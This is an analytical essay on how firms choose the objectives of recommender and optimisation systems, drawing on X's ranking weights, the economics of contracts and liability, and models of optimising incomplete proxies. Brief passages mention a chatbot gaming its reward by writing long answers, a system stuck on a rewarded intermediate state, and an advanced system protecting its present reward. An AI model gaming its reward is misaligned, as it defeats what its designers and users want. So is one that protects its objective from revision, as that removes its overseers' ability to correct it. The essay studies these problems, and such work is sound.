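# Commercial incentives and the specification of objectives in optimisation and recommender systems

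## What an optimisation system is told to do, and what is left out

An optimisation system is software that scores its options on a measured quantity and picks the highest-scoring one. Firms use such systems to order the posts in a feed, set prices, target adverts, choose patients for extra care and tune chatbots towards answers that people rate highly. The *objective* is the quantity that a firm builds the system to maximise. What the firm or its users really want (an informed reader, a healthier patient, a customer who comes back next year) is usually hard to record, so the firm uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that it hopes will rise and fall with the real aim.

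Recommender systems, which choose items for each user from a large stock, show the difficulty. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform managers and journalists, traces how their proxies changed. In the mid-1990s, a system called GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion forums to rate posts, and Netflix began with star ratings. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to recorded behaviour, known as *engagement*, such as clicks, purchases, comments, shares and time spent. Early news recommenders took a click on a headline as the sign that a story had value for the reader, but people also click on clickbait, which lacks that value.

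### The weighted score

A modern feed starts from a pool of candidate posts. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed number, the weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give the version that leaked documents attributed to TikTok:

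score = P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E(playtime) × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the user's expected watch time, and each w is a weight. The formula shows which four behaviours counted, but not how large the weights were.

The size matters a great deal. In an invented example, post A is more likely to get a like and post B is more likely to get a comment.

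| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 30 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

Suppose a feed ranks two posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes and comments, and post A is expected to get more likes but fewer comments than post B. B ranks first if a comment counts as much as 30 likes, but A ranks first if it counts as much as two, and the order flips at about 3.3. The predictions are the same in both cases, so a more accurate model would not settle which weight to use. How much a comment should count is a business decision that data on who comments cannot settle. If people comment on B because they are quarrelling, a firm that picks 30 has decided to show more quarrels, even if nobody there described the decision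 that way. Facebook's 2018 reweighting is the best-known case of a firm changing such weights.

According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually set the weights by hand, using user surveys, their own judgement and *A/B tests*, experiments that give random groups of users different versions of a system and compare the results. Researchers have tried to derive good weights mathematically, but designers have few guidelines. They keep the simple sum partly because they can understand and adjust it.

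How a firm earns money affects what it chooses to measure. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers, describes the usual pattern. A retailer such as Walmart earns money on each purchase and may want to steer shoppers towards profitable items. A service funded by adverts, such as YouTube, may want more clicks, because clicks lead to more adverts seen. A subscription service such as Netflix may want engagement, because engaged subscribers tend to stay. However, an engagement objective does not by itself prove commercial pressure, because any service needs users to fulfil its purpose, however it is funded. Partnership on AI observes that engagement also dominates at public-interest news organisations, including the BBC.

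### A working objective: X's published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, starting in 2023, so outsiders can examine an objective in use. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites one reading of the code, in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already changed the file once since releasing it.

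X (2026) describes the present design in the documentation for its May release. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes some of these, including duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network adapted from Grok, the chatbot model of X's sister company xAI, then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen listed actions. Eleven are ordinary engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts, and four are negative signals ("not interested", mute, block and report). The system adds up the weighted predictions to score each post, lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score, and runs a final check for content such as spam and violence.

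The working weights followed on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a given viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X explained this the next day in a note added to the code, after readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so without a very large weight it would have little effect.

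Under the August weights, with a comment treated as a reply, the invented posts A and B score 0.20 and 0.30. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that B will be reported, which is unusually high by X's account, B's score drops by 0.234 to 0.066, well below A's.

X has kept changing the numbers. The newest release came out after 24 November 2026, and the figures for it come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. His values are therefore less reliable than the August ones, though his August figure for "not interested" matches Antipov's.

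| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | Newest release (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Only the proportions between the weights matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the feed unchanged. Mick presents the new "not interested" figure as a heavier penalty, and it is heavier relative to most of the weights in the table. But the weight on a like has grown faster, so one predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes, down from about 86 in August.

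A firm can also shift its objective without changing a weight. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk, who owns X, had announced two changes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes them as one model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and another that finds posts people will read to the end. X has not disclosed how much either will count. Reading time is a flawed proxy because, as IBTimes UK notes, a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

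### Objective, constraints and monitoring

The most direct way for a firm to improve the objective itself is to add what engagement misses. A *non-engagement signal* is evidence of value other than behaviour on the item, such as a survey answer or a quality rating. For example, according to Partnership on AI, Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with a recommendation. A firm can train a model to predict those answers and add the prediction to the score as another weighted term. But survey answers are scarce, because people do not open an app to fill in surveys and too many questions lower the response rate. Those who answer also differ from those who don't. Leaving users to correct the feed themselves does little, since platform staff at the workshop reported that only one or two per cent ever adjust a control.

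A *constraint* is a limit that the system must respect whatever the effect on the objective. The filter that removes a blocked author's posts is a constraint because it applies whatever their score, but the weight of −234 on a report is not, because enough predicted replies can outweigh it. X's code also has rules that lower a post's score without removing the post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August release, an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent, while a post from a stranger keeps 75 per cent.

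The same code shows some of the system's constraints, which come from several sources. Users set a few when they mute a word or block an account. Legislators set others. For example, one filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. Advertisers have an interest in a third kind. The step that inserts adverts rearranges the ranked posts so that adverts appear only beside content that X classes as safe for brands. X sets the rest as company policy, part of which is private. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers would use them.

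Before launch, a firm may also track a *guardrail metric* during an A/B test and block a change if the metric falls too far. Some guardrails protect users, while others protect revenue and can block a change that users like.

*Monitoring* is measurement after launch that is meant to reveal harm the objective does not count. Firms can use surveys, complaint records and *holdouts*, which are random groups of users kept on an old version for months to measure long-run effects. X's code has a slot for a survey at position 12 in the feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It also has a mechanism for withholding a fixed share of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments. That share is zero by default, though X may run long experiments elsewhere. Public accounts cover who picks the weights reasonably well, but they contain much less about who decides what a firm will measure after launch or who has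 the authority to act on a bad result.

A *specification gap* exists where all three leave out something that matters to users, third parties or the firm. Some gaps are *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the decision-maker. De Biasio and colleagues mention an example from online retail, where a recommender that favours high-margin items can push sellers to raise their prices, so shoppers pay more because of the retailer's choice.

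### A wrong objective and an underspecified model

A system can also go wrong when its objective is sound. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. The test cannot distinguish between these models because it uses the same kind of data as the training. In one experiment, they trained several models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers used during training. The models did about equally well on the usual test but performed differently on pictures from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

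In that case the objective, correct diagnosis, was right, but the test was too weak to identify a model that would keep meeting it. A feed that rewards quarrels has the wrong objective. Its model may predict comments perfectly for every user and in every language, and the more accurate its predictions, the more quarrels people see. A firm can address underspecification by stress-testing models on new cameras, regions or groups of users before choosing one, but those tests would not reveal a wrong objective, because they check whether the system achieves what the firm asked for. Addressing either problem costs money, so commercial pressure may affect both, but evidence that it affects one is not evidence that it affects the other.

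### Why a gap stays open

A specification gap can persist for four reasons, which look alike from outside the firm. People in the firm may not have thought of the harm. They may have judged that closing the gap would take too much effort, for instance because it needed labelled examples in forty languages. They may have launched the system planning to fix the gap later. Or they may have left the gap because closing it would have cut revenue. In the last three cases it is a *known gap*, one that people in the firm had identified before or during the harm.

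Mick reports that the newest release of X's code contains a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of some strangers' posts by 70 per cent. It would apply to posts with an unusually high ratio of reposts to likes, or far more link clicks than normal, a pattern X labels "negativity". An outsider cannot tell from the code why the rule is off. It may be waiting for a test, or it may have failed one, either because it caught harmless posts or because people spent less time on the app.

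Telling the causes apart requires a firm's internal records. A dated memo can establish that staff knew about a harm. An engineering estimate shows how much work a fix would have taken, and a schedule shows whether anyone planned to carry it out and how often it was postponed. The clearest sign that revenue was the cause is an A/B test in which the fix worked but revenue or engagement fell, and managers then declined to launch it. Oversight is the hardest cause to prove, because a lack of records is equally consistent with a harm that nobody could have foreseen and a firm that preferred not to look.

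The causes also overlap. A fix planned for next quarter can slip every quarter because the engineers always have something more profitable to build, which makes "later" and "too much effort" partly commercial reasons. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Hiring more staff can solve a shortage of engineering time, but it won't bring about a fix that managers have already tested and rejected.

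Revenue should arguably be a rare reason for leaving something out of an objective. De Biasio and colleagues explain that recommendations that favour profitable items too heavily damage trust, and that customers who lose trust resist the recommendations or leave. A firm that looks far enough ahead would then correct the objective in its own interest. This argument holds only if the people harmed are customers who can leave, which is often untrue of externalities, and if the firm measures results for long enough. A two-week A/B test would record the clicks lost to a fix but not the customers it keeps the following year.

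## Economic models of how much care a firm takes

Economists studied incomplete instructions long before computer scientists did. A complete contract would settle what each party owes the other in every possible event, and in practice nobody can write one. A deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't settle what the parties owe each other if a hurricane destroys the crop. In computer science, a reward is an objective in the form of a score that a learning system is trained to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the rewards of AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. The table lists their six pairs of reasons with invented examples from a social media feed.

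| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Example from a feed |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every event | Designers cannot think of every side effect | Nobody foresees that a weight on comments will favour quarrels |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money | A test in a small language costs more than the team will spend |
| No court could verify the term | No known technique can teach the goal | "A well-informed reader" has no reliable measure |
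| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The team launches with clicks and means to add survey answers |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Designers expect a third party to fill the gap | The firm waits for a regulator to set a limit |
| One party gains by leaving a term out | Designers hide information from the system, or an advanced system protects its present reward | The firm knows that some popular posts mislead readers and keeps quiet |

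Of the reasons for leaving an objective incomplete, the cost of design is the closest to an ordinary business decision. People who draft contracts stop adding clauses when the next one would take more thought than it is likely to save. Designers of a feed can make the same calculation about another survey or batch of labelled posts. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the contract framework to chatbots and list the cost of collecting human judgements among the obstacles to a fuller objective. They warn that a chatbot trained to be helpful may learn to give long answers, because length can raise its score without helping the user.

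Stopping work on a specification early is sensible if the person who decides to stop also bears the losses from its gaps. The parties to a contract are roughly in that position, but a firm that sets the objective of a feed may not be, because users and outsiders bear part of the losses.

Planned iteration can be a reasonable choice. Economists have found cases where parties could write a complete contract but do better not to, because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers of AI systems often face this choice, and that it depends on how much harm the unfinished version could do in the meantime. However, renegotiation protects both sides of a contract because both must agree to the new terms, and users of a feed have no such say. Contract theorists also observe that the old terms become the starting point for bargaining over new ones. Similarly, a firm's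 objective can already be earning money by the time staff know what it leaves out, and managers then measure the cost of a fix against those earnings.

The pairing for strategic behaviour is the loosest in the table. In the contract literature, someone who knows a term is missing may keep quiet because raising it would weaken their bargaining position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say this applies less obviously to AI, since designers don't bargain with their machines. Their technical parallel is that designers hide some information from a system during training so that it performs better on new data. But the contract version fits a firm and its users rather well, because a firm that leaves a known gap open to protect revenue is withholding a term its users would have asked for.

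### The standard model of care

The economics of accident law can help predict how much care a firm will take to close such gaps. In the simplest model in Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a person spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. If the person must pay for the whole harm, their private costs equal society's, so they choose that level without being told what it is.

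A firm that sets an objective often expects to bear only part of the harm, and the model needs one more number to allow for that. Let s be the firm's effort on specification, such as looking for side effects, adding terms to the objective and testing the result. Effort costs c(s), and the chance of a harmful failure, p(s), falls as effort rises. A failure does harm H, of which the firm expects to bear a share λ through lost customers, damages, fines and bad publicity. The firm chooses s to minimise its own expected bill:

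c(s) + λp(s)H

It adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens where

c′(s) = −λp′(s)H

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the resulting fall in the harm that the firm expects to pay for. The socially optimal level of effort satisfies the same equation with λ = 1.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose H is $100m, p(s) = 0.5e^(−s), and each unit of effort costs $5m. The condition becomes 5 = 50λe^(−s), which gives s = ln(10λ). The table compares the effort chosen by a firm that bears a fifth of the harm with the level that is best for society.

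| | No effort | Firm's choice (λ = 0.2) | Society's choice (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort s | 0 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| Spending on effort | $0 | $3.5m | $11.5m |
| Chance of failure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm | $50m | $25m | $5m |
| Total cost to society | $50m | $28.5m | $16.5m |
| Bill for a firm with λ = 0.2 | $10m | $8.5m | $12.5m |

Taking the level of care that is best for society, rather than the level it would choose itself, would cost this firm an extra $4m and spare everyone else $16m of expected harm. A firm with a share of a tenth or less would spend nothing. Even the level that is best for society leaves a one in twenty chance of failure, because further effort would cost more than the harm it prevents. A harmful failure on its own is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

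### Saving effort and protecting revenue

Suppose the firm has stopped at 0.69 units of effort, and its staff then find a constraint, such as a rule barring one kind of post from recommendations, that would remove the remaining $25m of expected harm. The constraint would take almost no engineering but would reduce revenue by $8m. Society would gain $17m, even if all the lost revenue counts as a social loss. The firm would decline, because it bears only a fifth of the harm and would save $5m while losing $8m.

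The firm underspends on effort and refuses the constraint because its share is low, but the two problems respond to different remedies. If shared testing tools halved the cost of effort, the firm would raise s to 1.39 and the chance of failure would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The constraint would then be less attractive, because it would save the firm only $2.5m. So a government that subsidised safety research could get better-tested systems while firms still turned down fixes that cost them sales.

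The firm's refusal also depends on timing. By the time the constraint turns up, the firm has already spent $3.5m on effort that it can't recover. If staff had thought of the constraint at the start, and the constraint alone could have removed all the harm, the firm would have adopted it, because the $8m of lost revenue is less than the total bill of $8.5m without it. If the constraint turns up only after the effort is spent, a law that raised the firm's share would first lead the firm to make more effort, and the firm would accept the constraint only once its share passed about 0.36.

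### Why the firm's share is below one

Shavell gives several reasons why those who cause harm may pay for only part of it. One is that suing can cost more than the victim lost. In his example, the harm is 100, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and care costing 1 would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. Victims don't sue, so nobody takes care, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the expected total cost of care, harm and lawsuits would be 4. Many harms from digital systems, such as a slightly inflated price, are small and spread over millions of people. Class actions can bundle such claims, but victims first have to notice the harm.

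Uncertainty about causes lowers the share further. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. If a feed caused three in ten cases of an illness among its users and nobody could tell which, a court applying that rule would find for the company every time. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which the company would pay three-tenths of the damages in every case. This restores the incentive to take care, provided the court can estimate the proportion.

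A firm may also lack the money to pay for the harm it causes. If its assets are worth less than the harm, it behaves as if the harm were only as large as those assets. This matters more for a start-up than for a large platform, unless the harm is enormous.

The legal standard also affects how much care a firm takes. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, and the court can judge only the care it can observe. Shavell's example of care that is hard to observe is how often a driver checks the mirror. A court can establish whether a firm ran the usual tests, but it will struggle to judge how carefully somebody chose the weight a recommender gives to a comment.

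A negligence rule also gives a careful firm no reason to limit the scale of its activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers, who are not liable for accidents that happen despite due care. Fares therefore do not cover the cost of those accidents, and people take too many rides. By the same reasoning, a firm whose ranking system meets the legal standard has no financial reason to count the remaining harm when it decides how widely to use the system.

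The share can also be too high. Damages greater than the harm lead firms to take excessive precautions. Courts that make mistakes in judging care can have the same effect, because firms then exceed the standard to be safe. These models are theoretical, and none gives a value of λ for a real platform.

### When only some of the work is measurable

How a firm rewards its staff can also skew an objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why so many employees earn a fixed wage when their employers could pay them for results. Their example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but critics replied that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect what it did not measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

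In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of the results and can tie pay to each one. When the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided, raising the pay for one task draws effort away from the others. The best rate of pay for an easily measured task therefore falls as the competing tasks get harder to measure, and it can fall to zero even when the measure is excellent.

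This applies to a team whose bonus depends on engagement, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend it to the system's own objective. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers. They suggest that the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the less reliable signal of cooperation has some influence on the car's behaviour, and that some objectives should leave out an easily measured outcome.

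The comparison between software and employees is imperfect. An employee's tasks compete for limited effort. Software does not get tired, but posts in a feed compete for places on the screen, so each post chosen for its clicks displaces another. The fixed wage also has no exact equivalent, because a teacher on a flat salary will usually still teach, while a ranking system without an objective has no basis for putting one post above another. The practical lesson is to put less weight on the measured behaviour, though doing so is likely to reduce recorded engagement and perhaps revenue.

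Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who uses the employer's machine. If the employer pays by output and cannot easily measure wear, the worker has a reason to run the machine too hard. User trust is like that machine in that it belongs to the firm, loses value slowly, and is hard to measure. A team whose bonus depends on this quarter's engagement may use up trust that would have earned the firm money for years. In this case the firm's owners lose too, so the problem can arise even when λ is close to one.

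Two of their remedies apply to how firms organise this work. One is to give tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another, so that neither employee has to choose between the two kinds of task. A platform can do this by setting up separate growth and safety teams. But both teams still work on the same ranking, and when a safety change reduces clicks, somebody has to decide whether to make it.

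The other remedy is a constraint. Employers who cannot measure a task well can protect it by restricting the activities that compete with it, as when a firm limits personal business during working hours. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that a company maximising profit under explicit rules will tend to settle at the edge of what they allow. They consider a company to be at that edge if it could earn more without the rule, and they take corporate lobbying against regulation as evidence that this is often the case. A slightly misplaced rule then does real damage, because the company is operating right at the limit. The mathematical result they rely on holds for linear problems, and they acknowledge that the best solution to other problems may lie well inside the limits. Their argument is still a reason to leave some margin when setting a constraint.

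### Competition in both directions

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers how a firm's choice changes when it has rivals. If the largest reward goes to the first company to develop a product, a company can improve its chances of being first by spending less on safety. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their spending too. The companies may finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. The paper is about companies racing to build AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to companies whose feeds compete for the same users' time.

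Suppose two firms that run feeds must each decide whether to adopt a costly constraint. The table gives invented annual profits for one firm, in millions of dollars.

| | Users do not react | Some users leave a careless feed | Many users leave a careless feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the constraint | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| This feed adopts it alone | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the rival adopts it | 13 | 8 | 5 |
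| Neither adopts it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let q be the probability the firm assigns to its rival adopting the constraint. If users do not react, adopting it is worth 10q + 2(1 − q) and refusing is worth 13q + 6(1 − q). Refusing is better for every value of q, so competition leads both firms to refuse and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both adopted the constraint. If some users leave a careless feed, the firm adopts the constraint when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If many users leave, competition forces the firm to adopt the constraint whatever it expects the rival to do.

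Askell and colleagues use a table of this form to identify five conditions that make companies more likely to show restraint: they trust their rivals to do the same, they gain more from joint restraint, they lose less if they are careful while others are not, they gain less by being careless while others are careful, and they suffer more if everybody is careless. Regulation and liability mainly affect the last two, because fines and damages make carelessness less profitable. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

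They acknowledge that the argument has limits. The race requires an advantage in being first, but companies that enter later can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. Real rivals also meet repeatedly, which lets them build trust and retaliate against cheating, so a single-round table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. A company can also fall short without choosing to, because it did not foresee the consequences of spending so little on safety.

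*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds that competition can increase care. It models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, probably because safety wins customers from rivals, which benefits the firm but adds little to the industry's total. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates. This matters for chatbots, since the provider usually does the original tuning. The result for the product firms is encouraging, but they could invest more than would maximise industry profit and still invest too little for society.

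The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to the pessimistic view. It warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

### The case that the market already rewards care

Shavell's model also supports an optimistic conclusion, that sellers will take the right amount of care even without legal liability if customers know the risk each seller poses. In his example, a restaurant that skimps on hygiene can charge less for meals, but customers who know its record will add the risk of food poisoning to the price and eat elsewhere.

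This can be powerful. In the earlier example, suppose that all the harm falls on the firm's paying customers, that they can see the risk, and that prices cover the cost of effort. Customers of the firm that stops at 0.69 units of effort pay $3.5m in prices and bear $25m in expected harm, a total of $28.5m. A rival that chooses the socially optimal level of effort can charge $8m more and still leave its customers $12m better off, so the careless firm must improve or lose its customers.

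A firm can lose money when investors, advertisers or employees react badly to its products, as well as when customers do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that Google was harmed with all four groups when its system tagged Black people in photographs as gorillas. They also cite Facebook's acknowledgement that pursuing short-term clicks can damage long-term engagement. Advertisers can be especially influential because they spend large sums and can take them elsewhere, which helps to explain why X's code keeps adverts away from posts it classes as unsafe for brands. Staff and investors may also care about the effects of the firm's products for reasons other than profit. Askell and colleagues therefore treat a purely profit-driven company as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating real companies as purely profit-driven can make them behave that way.

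On this view, a firm that harms its users by maximising engagement has made a commercial mistake, which it will correct once it measures the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest one way to measure it, based on the economic idea of selling a business to its manager, who then has an incentive to run it well. A designer could reward a photo-tagging system for network growth, advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags.

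Customers can reward a firm for taking care only if they can compare it with other firms. In Shavell's example, if diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, they cannot tell when one restaurant has made its kitchen safer, so it cannot charge more for its meals. All the restaurants then take too little care, even though diners are right about the average risk. Social media feeds may have a similar problem. Many people believe that social media in general wastes their time or spreads falsehoods, but each sees only their own feed and has little basis for judging whether one company's ranking is better than another's. Advertisers are better able to judge, since they can pay specialists to check where their adverts appear.

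The people harmed must also be able to make the firm pay. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the victim of a sexual image made with somebody else's AI tool cannot cancel a subscription the way an unhappy subscriber can. Better information about profit does not solve this problem, because even a system that maximised the firm's true long-run profit would count such harm only to the extent that it reduced that profit. The share λ would therefore still limit care. Some users also cannot leave in practice, because their friends or customers are all on the same platform.

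Finally, the firm has to look far enough ahead. Askell and colleagues expect companies to take proper account of safety when they plan for long-term dealings with customers and regulators. A constraint that costs $8m this year and then keeps customers worth $3m a year pays for itself within three more years, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue has good reason to reject it. Some companies have measured long-run gains from restraint in their own experiments.

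## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete measure

In the accident model in the last section, a gap causes a fixed loss, H. In an optimising system, the loss also depends on how strongly the system optimises. A feed that slightly favours posts with many comments may suit users better than a chronological one, but a feed that maximises comments may be worse than either. Researchers have built several mathematical models to work out when this happens. All of the models are heavily simplified, and some of their results reverse when a single assumption changes.

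### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, and the designer wants more of each. The designer's satisfaction is U(s), where s lists the current level of each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The designer gives the system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising the proxy towards its highest possible value.

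The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of their levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality. The table follows this example from an invented starting point, with every floor set at zero.

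| | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designers gain at first, because giving up a little diversity brings in a lot of revenue. After the midway point, giving up more diversity leaves them worse off, though a team that watched only the proxy would still see improvement. Gaining the last 1 per cent of the proxy sacrifices about 12 per cent of the total value.

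The last row follows from the general result that whenever the process settles, everything missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If some diversity remained, the system could cut it slightly, use the space to raise revenue and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

The loss in the table is modest because diversity cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where the floor is much lower. It concerns the states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

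{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose that, for every level of satisfaction u, the set of possible states that the designer finds at least as good as u is bounded (strictly, compact). Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it counts eventually reduces the designer's satisfaction to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. The condition is also necessary, because if the set is unbounded for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a system can keep increasing forever without this loss being guaranteed.

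The condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. It fails if attributes always trade at the same rate. For example, if U and C were both sums of the four levels, the system could swap well-being for revenue indefinitely without changing the total. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises without limit, whereas engineers can stop a real one. The theorem is better evidence of which way a neglected attribute will move than of how much damage will result.

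The designer in this model values all four attributes, so the designer bears the loss. A firm that cared only about revenue would be satisfied with the outcome in the last row, and the lost diversity and well-being would be externalities. The same mathematics can therefore describe a firm that defeats its own aims or one that achieves them at its users' expense.

### Why updating the objective helps

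In the table, the proxy was a good one until the midway point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the extra satisfaction from an attribute per unit of resource it uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, this sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so optimising a proxy that counts revenue and ignores diversity increases utility. Midway, the sensitivity is 1/10 for all four attributes. After that, it is higher for diversity and well-being, so the designers should stop optimising or change the proxy.

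Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement over small changes. A designer who keeps revising the proxy can accumulate these improvements, as long as the system does not change the world faster than the designer reacts. They assume the system is efficient, meaning it gives up diversity only when the proxy gains from it. Without that assumption, the system might destroy much diversity for a trivial gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

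Another solution is to constrain the system to keep every left-out attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the list of attributes to protect is long and partly unknown. If designers could combine this constraint with regular revision, and let the system trade only the most sensitive attributes against the least sensitive, the system would eventually reach the best possible state.

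Besides a willingness to iterate, revision requires someone to measure what the proxy omits, because the turning point cannot be detected from the proxy alone. Someone must also be willing to halt a system while its revenue is still rising. Between the midway and late rows, revenue rises by 40 per cent while total value falls by a fifth.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system passes through an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the system then has to wait a very long time before it can earn M again. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each time step spent in the intermediate state, the system maximises its proxy reward by staying there forever. A feed that scores each opening of the app, as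 well as finding something worth reading, risks the same error. The result depends on the long wait, because the system would earn more reward by pursuing the goal if it could return there within about twenty time steps.

### When behaviour misleads about what users want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. It compares the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

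In their model, a user reads a stream of items and has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item and gives up W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. After each item it still wants more with probability q, which they call span. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But the impulsive self may keep the user reading, with probability p after each item, which they call moreishness. This gives:

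items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

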